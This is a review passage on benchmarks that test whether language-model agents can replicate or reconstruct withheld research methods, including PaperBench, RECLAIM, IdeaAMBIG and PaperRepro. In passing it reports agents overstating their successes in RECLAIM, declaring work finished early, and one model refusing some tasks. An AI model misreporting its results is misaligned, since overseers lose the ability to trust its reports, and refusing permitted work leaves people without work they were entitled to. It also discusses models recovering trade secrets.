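# How well language models reconstruct withheld research methods from partial descriptions

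## What it means to reconstruct a withheld method

Reconstructing a withheld method means working out how someone obtained a result, given only an incomplete account of what they did. A chemist does this when she tries to make a compound described in a rival's paper. In recent years researchers have given large language models the same task. They start with a method they know in full and hide some or all of it. The hidden part, which may be a procedure, a piece of code, a setting or an idea, is the withheld method. The researchers then give the model a partial description, such as the text of a paper, a hint, a list of earlier references or just the research question, and compare the model's version with the original.

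One reason for interest in these tests is that scientists want results that others can rebuild from the published text, and often they do not have them. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, cite a survey in which 70% of scientists reported failing to reproduce someone else's result and more than half reported failing to reproduce their own. In language processing, the field the review covers, researchers who recreated or reran earlier systems under the same conditions obtained 513 scores that could be compared with the originals, and only 77 were identical. Researchers can easily test a methods section by giving it to a language model and seeing where the model goes wrong. Lin and Sie (2026), in *Quantifying the Reproducibility of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models*, propose this for astrophysics.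 They reason that if several strong models all leave out the same step, the text probably lacks it, though they concede that nobody can yet fully distinguish gaps in the text from weaknesses in the model.

Organisations that withhold methods on purpose want to know whether the omission protects them, so a high score that a scientist would welcome would worry them. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), trade secrecy has become the default protection for algorithms and source code, partly because copyright and patents suit them poorly. To count as a trade secret, information must not be generally known, it must have economic value because the public does not know it, and its holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Companies that keep such secrets still publish results, give talks and announce products, and if a model can work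 out the method from these, leaving out the details gives little protection. An outsider might also combine several pieces of information that reveal little separately, which is called mosaic inference and is one argument for need-to-know rules inside an organisation.

### The vocabulary

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, arguments and code on request. An agent is a language model that can act over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and responding to errors. It acts through a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and a search procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" in nearly the same sense, for the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

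A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. Testers use it to pick methods that the model cannot have read about. If the answer was in the training data, which is called contamination, the test measures memory. The dates that developers state are only a rough guide. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models know about financial events, lists February 2025 as Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff for reliable knowledge and July 2025 as its cutoff for training data. A method published in April 2025 would seem new enough by the February date but could still be in the training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using the model's release date as a strict upper bound on the cutoff, unless the provider later updates the system prompt. Leakage is a separate problem, in which the answer or a strong clue to it appears in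 what the model receives or can look up during the test.

Reproduction means running a paper's released code and obtaining the same result. Replication means reimplementing a method from its description and obtaining a consistent result. Rediscovery means arriving at a known idea or finding without being given it.

The literature does not always follow these definitions of reproduction and replication. Belz and colleagues compare definitions from several sources and find them incompatible. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, swapped its definitions of the two words after a standards body asked it to match other sciences. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) had already pointed out that the association's original definitions contradicted an older convention. Tests of language models are inconsistent too. *From Reproduction to Replication*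 (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) uses both words as defined above. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses "reproducibility" for reimplementing an experiment from a description, which is replication by those definitions. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate papers from scratch, then reruns their code on a fresh machine to check that it generates the results, a phase it calls "reproduction".

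### The parts of a test

Any such test has a hidden part, a given part, a budget and a rule for what counts as a match. Better designs also have a control. The table lists the hidden part, the given part and the matching rule for five tests, including *Reconstruction* (2026), a rediscovery benchmark that gives a model a paper's earlier references and checks whether it can recover what the paper proposed.

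| Test | Hidden from the model | Given to the model | Rule for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace and colleagues | The authors' code and other online replications | The paper, with clarifications from its authors | Weighted share of rubric items that pass |
| Kim and colleagues | One to five functions of the authors' code; the paper's numerical results | The rest of the code, the paper, the command that runs the experiment | Every result within 5% of what the original code produces |
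| Zhao and colleagues | The next, faster version of a training script | The current script and up to three kinds of hint | Fraction of speedup recovered |
| *Reconstruction* | A paper's title, abstract and idea | References from before its publication | Match rate |
| Lin and Sie | The method of a then unpublished paper | Its title; or title and abstract; or those and the methods section | A scale of scientific validity from 0 to 3 |

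Scores depend on the tools and budget a model is given. Starace and colleagues gave each agent a graphics processor, a web browser and up to 12 hours, while Kim and colleagues allowed 50 actions, 30 minutes and one dollar of model use. Kim and colleagues also found that GPT-4o solved 8.3% of tasks when its scaffold fixed the sequence of steps and 35.3% when it could choose its next action, so a score measures the model and scaffold together. The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves, and for GPT-4o it rose from 35.3% with one attempt to 48.2% with five. The higher figure applies only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. A competitor trying to copy a faster training procedure usually can, because it only has to time the run.

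Match rules fall into those that check the output and those that check the method. Zhao and colleagues check the output. Their tasks come from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they compute

fraction of speedup recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_record),

where t_old is the training time of the current script, t_record the time of the faster script that humans wrote next, and t_agent the time of the agent's own script. A value of 1 means that the agent gained as much as the humans did, by whatever means. *Reconstruction* checks the idea: an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer against a rubric or reference, reads each proposal, and the match rate is the share of proposals that it says agree with the withheld answer. Starace and colleagues also use an LLM judge, for a rubric that covers both code and results.

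Rules that compare procedures can disagree with rules that compare results. Lin and Sie point out that several algorithms may give indistinguishable results, so matching the output does not prove that the model found the same procedure. Which kind of rule matters depends on who is asking. An astronomer checking whether a methods section is complete cares about the procedure. A company guarding a faster training recipe loses its advantage once a rival trains equally fast, even if the rival uses a different recipe.

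### Three gaps, and an invented recipe

Withheld methods can be missing very different amounts of information. In an invented example, a company has cut the time it needs to train a small language model from 100 minutes to 60, using a recipe with three parts.

- *The idea.* Stop showing the model any document that no longer teaches it anything. A much smaller helper model, training alongside, decides which documents those are.
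- *The implementation.* About 200 lines of code track the helper's error on every document and rebuild the training batches during the run, without leaving the processors idle.
- *The setting.* The helper rechecks the documents every 500 steps. At 5,000 steps the gain disappears, and at 50 the checking takes longer than it saves.

Suppose the company publishes the idea and the code but leaves out one setting, the number 500. An agent that can run experiments will try 50, 500 and 5,000 and time each one, so a rival can recover the setting with some computing and little thought. Missing settings can still be a serious problem for anyone who can't run those experiments. Belz and colleagues report that results in language processing have shifted surprisingly far with choices such as the threshold for rare words or the treatment of ties. A missing step is worse than a missing number, because the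 reader can't tell from the text that anything was left out. Audits of what papers omit test for missing steps directly. Whole-paper replication tests for them too, though PaperBench does so to a lesser degree because the clarifications that Starace and colleagues collected from the original authors fill some of the gaps beforehand.

Now suppose the company describes everything in prose, including the 500, but withholds the code. Only the implementation is missing. The agent knows what to build, but it has to write the bookkeeping code, find the bugs and keep the processors busy. Kim and colleagues test this with their deleted functions, Zhao and colleagues when they supply hints, and Starace and colleagues when they ask for a whole codebase.

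If the company announces only that training now takes 40% less time, the idea itself is missing. The agent has no list of values to try and must think of dropping documents, among all the things one could change about a training run. *Reconstruction* tests whether an agent can supply a missing idea, and so do Zhao and colleagues in the runs where they give no hint.

Lin and Sie tested whether three frontier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet) could reconstruct a single method, which estimates the full spectrum of a distant icy body from its brightness in a few colour bands. They gave the models more and more of the manuscript. Given only the title, every model used a generic statistical technique and produced physically meaningless spectra. With the abstract, all three found the central idea, which is to compress known spectra into a few components. With the methods section,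 they wrote working code for the whole pipeline, and its average predictions were sound. But all three produced error bands that were too narrow, mostly because their code treated the components as independent. The original method used a Gaussian copula to preserve the correlations between components, which the manuscript had not mentioned. Lin and Sie added the missing description before publication.

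This is mostly a case of an unstated detail. But when Lin and Sie generated further implementations with the copula spelled out, some models still largely ignored it, so a better text would have closed only part of the gap. The study covers only one method.

### Why a score needs a control

In the invented recipe example, if an agent reads the company's prose description and cuts the training time to 70 minutes, its fraction of speedup recovered is (100 − 70) / (100 − 60) = 0.75. This score alone does not show that the description revealed most of the secret.

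Whether the publication gave the method away depends on the no-description control, in which the same agent works with the same starting script, tools and budget but without the description. With the description, the agent scores 0.75. If it reaches 72 minutes without the description, it scores 0.70, so the description contributed only 0.05. The agent would have found most of that speed anyway, perhaps through tricks unrelated to dropping documents. In that case the company need not regret the publication, but it should ask what its secret was worth, since a rival with no information gets nearly as far. If the agent reaches only 98 minutes without the description, it scores 0.05, so the description contributed 0.70 and the publication gave the method away.

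Subtracting the control's score has limits. If the control already scores 0.90 on a scale that ends at 1, a description can add at most 0.10, so a small difference may only mean that the task was easy. With a handful of runs per condition, a difference of 0.05 may be noise. The control's score also doesn't show whether an agent did well unaided because it reasoned well or because the method was in its training data. Distinguishing these requires separate checks for contamination.

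Giving a model a description of the method has helped much more in some tests than in others. Kim and colleagues deleted one function at a time from published code and ran GPT-4o with and without the paper. It solved 35.3% of the 85 tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. The agent could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code, so the pass rate in that setting is a very poor measure of how well the model reads a method description. The paper helped more as more functions were deleted, and with four missing, the agents without it failed completely. Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect of description. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average, while the best results with pseudocode, from OpenAI's o3-mini, were around 40%. But DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently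 because it tried to implement the complicated change and broke the script. These models are from early 2025, and newer ones may handle hints better.

Some tests cannot easily include a control in which the agent gets no description of the method. Zhao and colleagues can withhold the hint and still tell the agent its goal, which is to train faster. When the task is to replicate an entire paper, only the paper describes the method and specifies which experiments to run, so an agent without it has nothing to attempt.

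## Replicating whole papers without the authors' code

Researchers lack a no-description control for whole papers, so they compare agents with people. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports one person's attempts to replicate 255 machine-learning papers that appeared between 1984 and 2017. He wrote his own code for each method without looking at the authors' code, and he excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before he succeeded. He also excluded papers by colleagues, advisers and close friends, because knowing how they write and work might have helped him. He replicated 162 of the 255 papers (63.5%).

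Raff counted a paper as replicated if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He didn't require exact matches. If a paper claimed a 700-fold speedup, for example, he accepted a 300-fold speedup. If it ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to agree. As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the published numbers. He left out papers from 2018 onwards because some replications take a long time, and counting unfinished ones as failures would have biased the results. The 63.5% replication rate is therefore that of an experienced researcher working under fairly forgiving rules on topics he had chosen.

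Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with successful replication. The strongest was readability, which he measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he believed he had implemented the whole method. That measure is partly circular, since a paper that omits a step will also need more readings. Success also varied with the detail of the pseudocode, the computing power required, whether the paper specified its hyperparameters (the settings a researcher chooses before training starts) and whether the authors answered his emails. Whether the authors had released code made no detectable difference. The emails matter for any comparison with agents, because an author who replies can fill a gap in the text.

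### PaperBench

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI tested agents on 20 papers, all spotlight or oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. As a substitute for emailing the authors, the agents received an addendum of clarifications from each paper's authors. Almost all of the authors had put their code online, so the testers blacklisted it along with any other online replications. A program searched the agents' logs for the blacklisted addresses, and reviewers checked the results. They found 10 violations in 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

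The agent has to produce a code repository with one script that runs every experiment. The testers rerun that script on a fresh machine, so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed into its files.

The agent's output is graded against a rubric that the agent never sees. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree whose root is a single requirement, to replicate the paper's core contributions. Below the root are the individual contributions, which divide into narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. These narrowest requirements are the leaves, and the 20 trees have 8,316 in total. Some leaves concern the code and pass if the source appears to implement a step correctly. Others concern execution and pass if a particular experiment ran. The hardest pass only if the results match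 the paper's.

Each leaf scores 1 or 0, and every node above it takes the weighted average of its children:

score(parent) = Σ wᵢ · score(childᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the importance that the rubric's writers gave to child i. The score at the root is the replication score. In an invented case, a paper has a main contribution with weight 2 and a minor one with weight 1. The main contribution has three leaves: correct code (weight 2), a completed run (weight 1) and matching numbers (weight 1). An agent writes the code correctly and runs it, gets the wrong numbers, and never starts on the minor contribution. It scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75 on the main contribution and (2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 0.5 overall. So an agent can score 50% without confirming a single result, and readers should not take an average replication score for the share of papers replicated, which is what Raff's 63.5% measures.

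Grading one attempt by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues use an LLM judge. For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the rubric, the requirement and the ten most relevant files from the submission. To check the judge, they had people grade partial replications of five papers and compared the verdicts. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed) with recall (the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed). The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on roughly one leaf in six. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of leaves if they aren't all in the same direction.

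In the 2025 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold scored highest, at 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who held or were studying for doctorates in machine learning to make three attempts at each of four papers. After a week, only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with 48 hours of human work, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, against 26.6% for o1. Taking the best of three attempts inflates the human score. o1 led at the start, made little progress after the first hour, and fell behind the human participants after about a day.

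o1 scored low partly because it often ended its run early, as did every other model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models reported either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they could not solve. Starace and colleagues therefore built a scaffold that removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work in small steps. With the same 12-hour limit, o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4%. Extending the limit to 36 hours added only 1.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse in the new scaffold, scoring 16.1%, probably because the prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

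Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report more recent scores on the full benchmark in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. They gave each agent 24 hours per paper. GPT-5.5 scored 29.45% in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and GLM-5 scored 33.73% in AiScientist, a scaffold that Chen and colleagues designed. AiScientist divides the work among specialised agents and keeps their plans, logs and failed attempts in shared files that later agents can read.

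| Model and scaffold | Hours per paper | Judge | Replication score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, simple scaffold | 12 | o3-mini | 13.2% | Starace and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple scaffold | 12 | o3-mini | 21.0% | Starace and colleagues |
| o1, unable to stop early | 12 | o3-mini | 24.4% | Starace and colleagues |
| o1, unable to stop early | 36 | o3-mini | 26.0% | Starace and colleagues |
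| GLM-5, simple scaffold | 24 | GPT-5.4 | 22.58% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 24 | GPT-5.4 | 29.45% | Chen and colleagues |
| GLM-5, AiScientist | 24 | GPT-5.4 | 33.73% | Chen and colleagues |

The rise from 2025 to 2026 is hard to interpret because the judge and the time limit both changed. A stricter or more lenient judge would shift every score in the bottom rows, so comparisons within those rows are safer. A better scaffold raised the same model's score by about 11 points, and AiScientist scored 6.4 points lower without the shared files. Scores also varied widely between papers. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on a paper about adapting image classifiers with learned masks and 1.5% on one about forgetting in reinforcement learning.

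Some published PaperBench scores are much higher, but they come from a cheaper variant called Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the code and nobody runs it. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% on this variant with Claude Sonnet 4.5, just above the 73.5% of a rival system, DeepCode. Starace and colleagues warn that Code-Dev scores correlate only weakly with scores on the full benchmark (r = 0.48 for o1). If the line they fitted to o1's scores also held for newer systems, 73.7% on Code-Dev would correspond to about 38% on the full benchmark, but the weak correlation makes this a rough guess.

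*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives newer models a similar test in other sciences, with 93 tasks from fields such as antenna design, photonics, computational chemistry and robotics. The agent gets the paper, a specification of which experiment to rebuild, and the simulation software that specialists in the field use. The testers then rerun its work from scratch and grade only what the rerun generates. GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average rubric score of 59.08%, but it passed the 90% mark for full success on only 13 tasks. On 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten model and scaffold combinations passed that mark.

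Wu and colleagues graded the stages of the work separately. GPT-6 Astra averaged 72.72% for setting up the scientific model and 69.35% for running it, but 52.76% for showing that the output supports the paper's claim. On a task about a photonic component called an edge coupler, it earned full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for showing that its output supported the published result. One reservation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten entrants, judged the requirements that needed scientific interpretation.

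### RECLAIM

PaperBench's testers hid code that almost anyone else could download. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, into three tiers by what their authors had released. It uses "reproduction" for success in every tier, although the Reimplement tier requires replication.

| Tier | What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Share of conference papers | Best agent's success rate |
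|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | Run the code or evaluate the model | 33% | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data, but no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 44% | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code; the datasets are public | Write the method from the paper | 13% | 15% |

(The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The shares come from an automated check of 687 papers, and the remaining 10% were unsuitable for the test.)

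Before the agents started, Salunkhe and colleagues chose one result from each paper for an agent to reproduce. They picked the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. For a method that tunes the prompts of vision-language models, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agent was given the target but had to work out the experiment's configuration. It also had a limit on GPU time, set separately for each paper and capped at 96 hours on an Nvidia H100. Only 20 of the 100 papers reported their computing needs clearly enough to copy, so the testers estimated the rest.

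Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audited each run. It traced every number in the agent's report to the execution that had produced it, and recomputed results from the saved files when the logs were unclear. A number that the agent had copied from the paper scored zero. Three human graders scored the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and the auditor agreed with them at an F1 of 0.82. This figure measures agreement on one verdict for each whole run, whereas PaperBench's 0.83 measures agreement on individual leaves, so the two are not directly comparable. Only one person graded each run, so agreement between human graders could not be measured.

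The agents' own reports were not a reliable substitute for the audit. Across the 400 runs, agents reported 128 successes and the auditor found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes where the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 where the auditor found 27.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest success rate in the Run and Retrain tiers, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had the highest in the Reimplement tier. All four agents did worst in the Reimplement tier, succeeding in 13 of 132 runs combined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's drop from 41% in the Run tier to 12% in the Reimplement tier is larger than chance would readily explain, but the gap between its Run and Retrain rates is not. Losing the code seems to lower an agent's success rate more than losing the weights. But the tiers contain different papers, so some of the drop may come from the papers themselves, for instance if authors who release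 no code also describe their methods less fully.

Salunkhe and colleagues ran each agent once per paper, so they do not rank agents with similar rates. They tested four cheaper models and left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of the cost, so stronger models may well do better. On the Retrain papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got at least a partial result in 22 of 33 runs, compared with 9 of 33 for MiniMax-M2.7. But no agent got the full result on more than 27% of those papers, so the stronger agents tested mostly got further without finishing more often.

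A language model also read the transcripts and labelled the main reason for each failure. In 76 runs the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody had replicated the papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot say whether the agent made a subtle mistake or the published number depended on a lucky random seed. The most common outright error, in 63 runs, was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and 38 of those runs were in the Reimplement tier. In 46 runs the agent ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file, such as a different version of the trained model. Stronger agents left their code unchecked less often but measured the wrong file just as often.

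Most failed runs ended before using their full computing budget, and on average they used 29% of it. On the papers with 96-hour budgets, the agents used 6.2% of the time, and 1 of the 48 runs succeeded. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that papers whose experiments need more computing time are also more complicated to rebuild, so a larger budget may not have helped.

### Working code, or a program to query

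The 41% in the Run tier is much lower than recent scores on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents also receive the authors' code and have to recover known results by running it. Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench. One explanation is that its designers kept only papers whose code demonstrably gives the published results, because they saw no point in testing agents on irreproducible papers. RECLAIM's testers confirmed only that the released files were available. Its agents had to install each paper's software on a cluster that seldom matched the authors' machines, and some packages had no prebuilt version for its processors. For 7 papers, the released settings contradicted the ones in the paper. The two benchmarks also tested different models, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these causes.

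MirrorCode, which Tom Adamczewski and colleagues released in 2026, requires an agent to rebuild an entire program without its source code. The agent can run a working copy of the original without limit and compare the two versions' outputs on the same input. A single query may therefore expose an error such as a wrongly rounded number. According to the paper's subtitle, AI can rebuild entire programs from behaviour alone.

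Someone replicating a paper rarely gets such quick feedback. According to Chen and colleagues, useful evidence arrives only after the experiments have run, and a wrong number may come from a misread paper, a bug, badly prepared data or the machine. An agent that trains a model for six hours and gets 71% accuracy where the paper has 79% has few clues about the cause. It can check its work along the way by comparing intermediate results with smaller figures in the paper, such as the size of a dataset or the score of a baseline.

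None of these benchmarks gave agents the same task with and without a target to check their work against, so the evidence that such a target helps is indirect. In RECLAIM's successful runs that involved rebuilding a method, the agent tested the rebuilt part against a figure from the paper before using much computing time. Chen and colleagues found that AiScientist spent more steps on validation and fewer on experiments in its better attempts at PaperBench papers than in its worse ones. Both patterns could also arise because an agent that understands a paper well can check its work more easily.

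A target can also lead an agent to stop early. Salunkhe and colleagues report that 97.4% of MirrorCode runs ended before the agent had used half of its token budget (tokens are the units of text a model processes), and that agents submitted their work once the visible tests passed. Any error those tests missed would stay in the program.

### What a replication score combines

Replication scores depend on the agent's understanding of the text, its engineering, its computing budget and its persistence, to degrees that vary by test. Understanding the text matters most when the paper leaves something out. PaperBench reduces this problem by adding clarifications in addenda, although other researchers have since audited its papers for details that are still missing. RECLAIM's agents had no such clarifications, so in its Reimplement tier a missing detail and a misunderstood one would both count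 as failures.

A run can fail because of software problems even when the paper's text is complete. In RECLAIM, 24 failures came from installing and building software, and 11 of them were MiniMax-M2.7's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran into some of the same missing packages, and on one paper it rebuilt the package from source. That success shows skill with software but doesn't show how well the model had read the paper.

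Computing power limited these agents less than one might expect. Starace and colleagues allowed each submission's script 12 hours on the fresh machine, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, so in most cases the agents can hardly have attempted the paper's experiments at full scale. Tight limits do matter. Salunkhe and colleagues cite NatureBench, a test that limits every task to four hours, whose designers attribute 24.4% of failed runs to lack of budget or time.

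Persistence is the easiest of these to change from outside, as o1's 11-point gain on PaperBench showed when it could no longer stop early. Longer runs are no guarantee of better ones, however. In PaperBenchX, Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 113 turns per task and scored 58.17%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 turns and scored 45.47%. (Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did those in its place.)

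A low replication score is therefore weak evidence that a description protects a method. The agent may have understood the method but failed to install a package, or stopped after an hour. A high score is better evidence that the description was sufficient, but only if the agent had not seen the code in training. Starace and colleagues expected such exposure to become a problem as newer models train on data that includes the 2024 papers' repositories. All of RECLAIM's agents are also newer than its papers, so the least exposed tier is Reimplement, where the authors released no code. To isolate the text's contribution, an experiment must vary only how much of the method the agent can see, as Kim and colleagues did by deleting functions.

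## Details that papers leave unstated, and whether models can supply them

An agent needs some detail of the method to meet almost any requirement in a PaperBench rubric, so researchers can also use the rubrics to measure how much of a method a paper's text contains. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) did this for 8,921 requirements from 23 papers, three more than Starace and colleagues had reported on. An LLM judge compared each requirement with an excerpt from the paper, but did not look at the authors' code, and cited the passage behind its decision. It labeled a requirement "sufficient" if the text fully specified what a replicator needs, "partial" if the text gave some of it but left out key details, and "absent" if the text did not address the requirement.

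| Kind of requirement | Number | Sufficient | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 3,942 | 37.3% | 54.9% | 7.8% |
| Running the experiments | 4,355 | 50.5% | 47.9% | 1.6% |
| Analysing the results | 624 | 60.6% | 36.9% | 2.6% |
| All | 8,921 | 45.4% | 50.2% | 4.4% |

Most gaps are steps that the papers described in part, since only 4.4% of the requirements had no basis in the text. The median paper fully specified 45.3% of its requirements, so a few badly written papers don't explain the result.

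The judge also tagged what was missing from each requirement it labelled partial or absent. Missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of the tags, vague descriptions 21.9%, and details given only by reference to another source 13.4%. The tags that Liu and colleagues list add up to 9,716, or about two for each of the roughly 4,870 underspecified requirements. If the judge never put the same tag on a requirement twice, the 2,558 tags for missing hyperparameters cover 29% of all requirements and just over half of the underspecified ones.

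Obtaining the data was the worst-described task. Papers fully specified only 5.4% of its requirements and did not mention 25.5%. No paper consistently gave download addresses, preprocessing scripts or data formats. Papers fully specified 30.0% of the evaluation requirements. The others often fell short because authors named a metric without explaining how they computed it, such as how they grouped values into bins.

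The 45.4% figure warrants caution because it rests on one language model's judgement, and that model rated itself highly confident in only 64% of its labels. Liu and colleagues also propose a new format to replace the research paper, so a large gap supports their case. More importantly, "sufficient" is a strict standard, since a researcher who knows the field can fill in many details that the text only half describes.

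Another of their experiments suggests that spelling out the details helps modestly. Agents attempted the same 150 tasks on 15 of the papers, either with the paper and its released code or with the new format, in which a program had compiled the same materials into organised files with the settings in one place. The success rate, weighted towards harder tasks, was 57.4% with the paper and code and 64.4% with the new format. Since agents had code to consult in both conditions, the experiment doesn't show how much missing details would lower the success rate of an agent that has only the text.

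### Whether models notice a gap

An agent that notices a gap can ask the authors, search for code or try several values, but one that misses it may unknowingly build a different method. In *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test whether gaps are noticed, using 660 descriptions of research methods that each contain one known gap. They count an omission as a gap only if it leaves open a decision that defines the method, so that two competent people could build materially different things from the same description. They exclude random seeds, hardware, and conventional batch sizes and optimiser settings, so many of the missing hyperparameters in Liu and colleagues' audit would probably not qualify.

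The benchmark sorts gaps into three types. *Incompleteness* means something is missing. For example, one description of a program that finds key points in images left out the final layer, which outputs 65 numbers for each grid cell. *Ambiguity* means the text can be read in more than one way, and *inconsistency* means parts of it conflict. Ten narrower categories record which part of the method the gap affects, such as the procedure, model architecture, data or evaluation.

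Of the 660 gaps, 163 are real. Ma and colleagues took 121 of them from GitHub discussions in which someone had asked about a paper's method and received an answer. The other 42 come from published reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. Language models did the first filtering, and two people then reviewed the candidates. Ma and colleagues created the remaining 497 gaps by writing complete descriptions of methods that someone had already replicated or carried out, then removing or altering one detail in each. Two researchers who did not know which gaps were artificial judged a sample of 100, and accepted 92% of the real gaps and 96% of the artificial ones as valid.

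Ma and colleagues tested 13 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Its first task was to decide whether a description was ready to implement. Of the 200 descriptions based on real gaps, half still had the gap and half had been repaired. The model judged 67.5% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It approved 31% of the flawed descriptions and rejected 34% of the sound ones. Only 1.5% of its answers gave both the right label and a fully sound reason. On artificial gaps it was right 86.5% of the time, perhaps because a deleted sentence is easier to notice than a real author's oversight.

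In the second task, every description had a gap and the model had to name it. On the real gaps, GPT-5.6 Sol named the right one in 16.0% of cases, a neighbouring decision in 17.8%, and something else in 66.3%. Ma and colleagues' headline score is lower, at 9.6%, because it also requires the model to assign the gap to the correct type and narrower category, and it averages over categories. When they scored only whether the model had found the right decision, its score on a sample of 50 real gaps rose from 10.0% to 40.0%. People did substantially better on the same sample. The best model's detection rate is therefore between one gap in six and two in five, depending on how the test is set up.

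To account for real problems that the model might have found and the annotators missed, Ma and colleagues kept only descriptions in which the annotated gap was valid, unique and the main obstacle. Of their original choices, 94.5% already met that standard. Some of the model's errors are also plain. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol judged a description of a graph attention network complete. This type of model weighs each neighbour of a point in a graph by its relevance, and the description left out a function (a LeakyReLU with a slope of 0.2) that the method applies between the raw relevance scores and the final weights.

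In tests by Ma and colleagues, the model's difficulty was mostly in noticing the gap. It requested the right information 80.6% of the time when told where the gap was, and 13.6% of the time when it had to find the gap first.

### Whether models fill it

Ma and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could supply missing details unaided, by having it write a complete description from each of 50 flawed ones. It recovered the missing detail in 14% of cases. When given the detail, it included it in 98%, which shows little more than that it can use information it is given. The annotators found unsupported assumptions in just 6% of the unaided descriptions, so the model seems mostly to have left the detail out rather than guessing.

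A program has to do something at every step, so code written from an incomplete description must fill the gap somehow. In a smaller study with 20 artificial gaps, Ma and colleagues examined code for the flawed descriptions. Of these programs, 45% passed every test but only 30% implemented the missing detail as the original had, so at least three of the 20 passed every test while carrying out a different method. With the missing details supplied, 85% passed every test and 90% implemented the detail faithfully.

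A human researcher with an incomplete methods section would look beyond the paper. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperRepro, an agent system built to do the same. They call its task reproduction, but it is replication because the system writes the code anew. PaperRepro looks for missing details in three places.

*Code from related papers.* Authors often leave out steps that earlier papers already carried out. Five language-model reviewers rank the papers that the target paper cites and whose code is public, according to how useful that code would be. The system keeps the best few and divides the target method into units, such as a loss function or a sampling step. For each unit it decides whether existing code will serve unchanged, needs adapting, or must be written from scratch. If two papers offer the same unit, it prefers the one with the higher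 score:

priority = relevance of the paper + 0.15 if the code needs no change.

For a recommendation method called PGL, the system needed code to build a graph that links similar items. FREEDOM, an earlier paper, scored 0.45 for relevance, and its total rose to 0.60 because its code needed no change. LATTICE, another earlier paper, scored 0.37 for relevance, and its code needed adapting. The system chose FREEDOM's version, which is consistent with PGL's official code.

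The system runs its code, reads the errors, logs and scores, and compares the scores with the reference results. It then edits the code and tries again until the difference is small enough or it runs out of attempts.

*Conventions across similar papers.* Before it sees the target paper, the system groups a training collection of papers by similarity of implementation and replicates them all. A language model looks for practices that recur in at least half of a group and improve results on a separate set of papers, and saves them for the system to consult on new papers. For recommendation methods, the first entries were engineering rules, such as keeping all data on the same processor. Later ones included training tricks, such as how to normalise a graph.

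Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers about recommendation, time series and graph learning. They measured the performance gap between the agent's code and the authors' code:

performance gap = |official score − agent's score| / the larger of the two,

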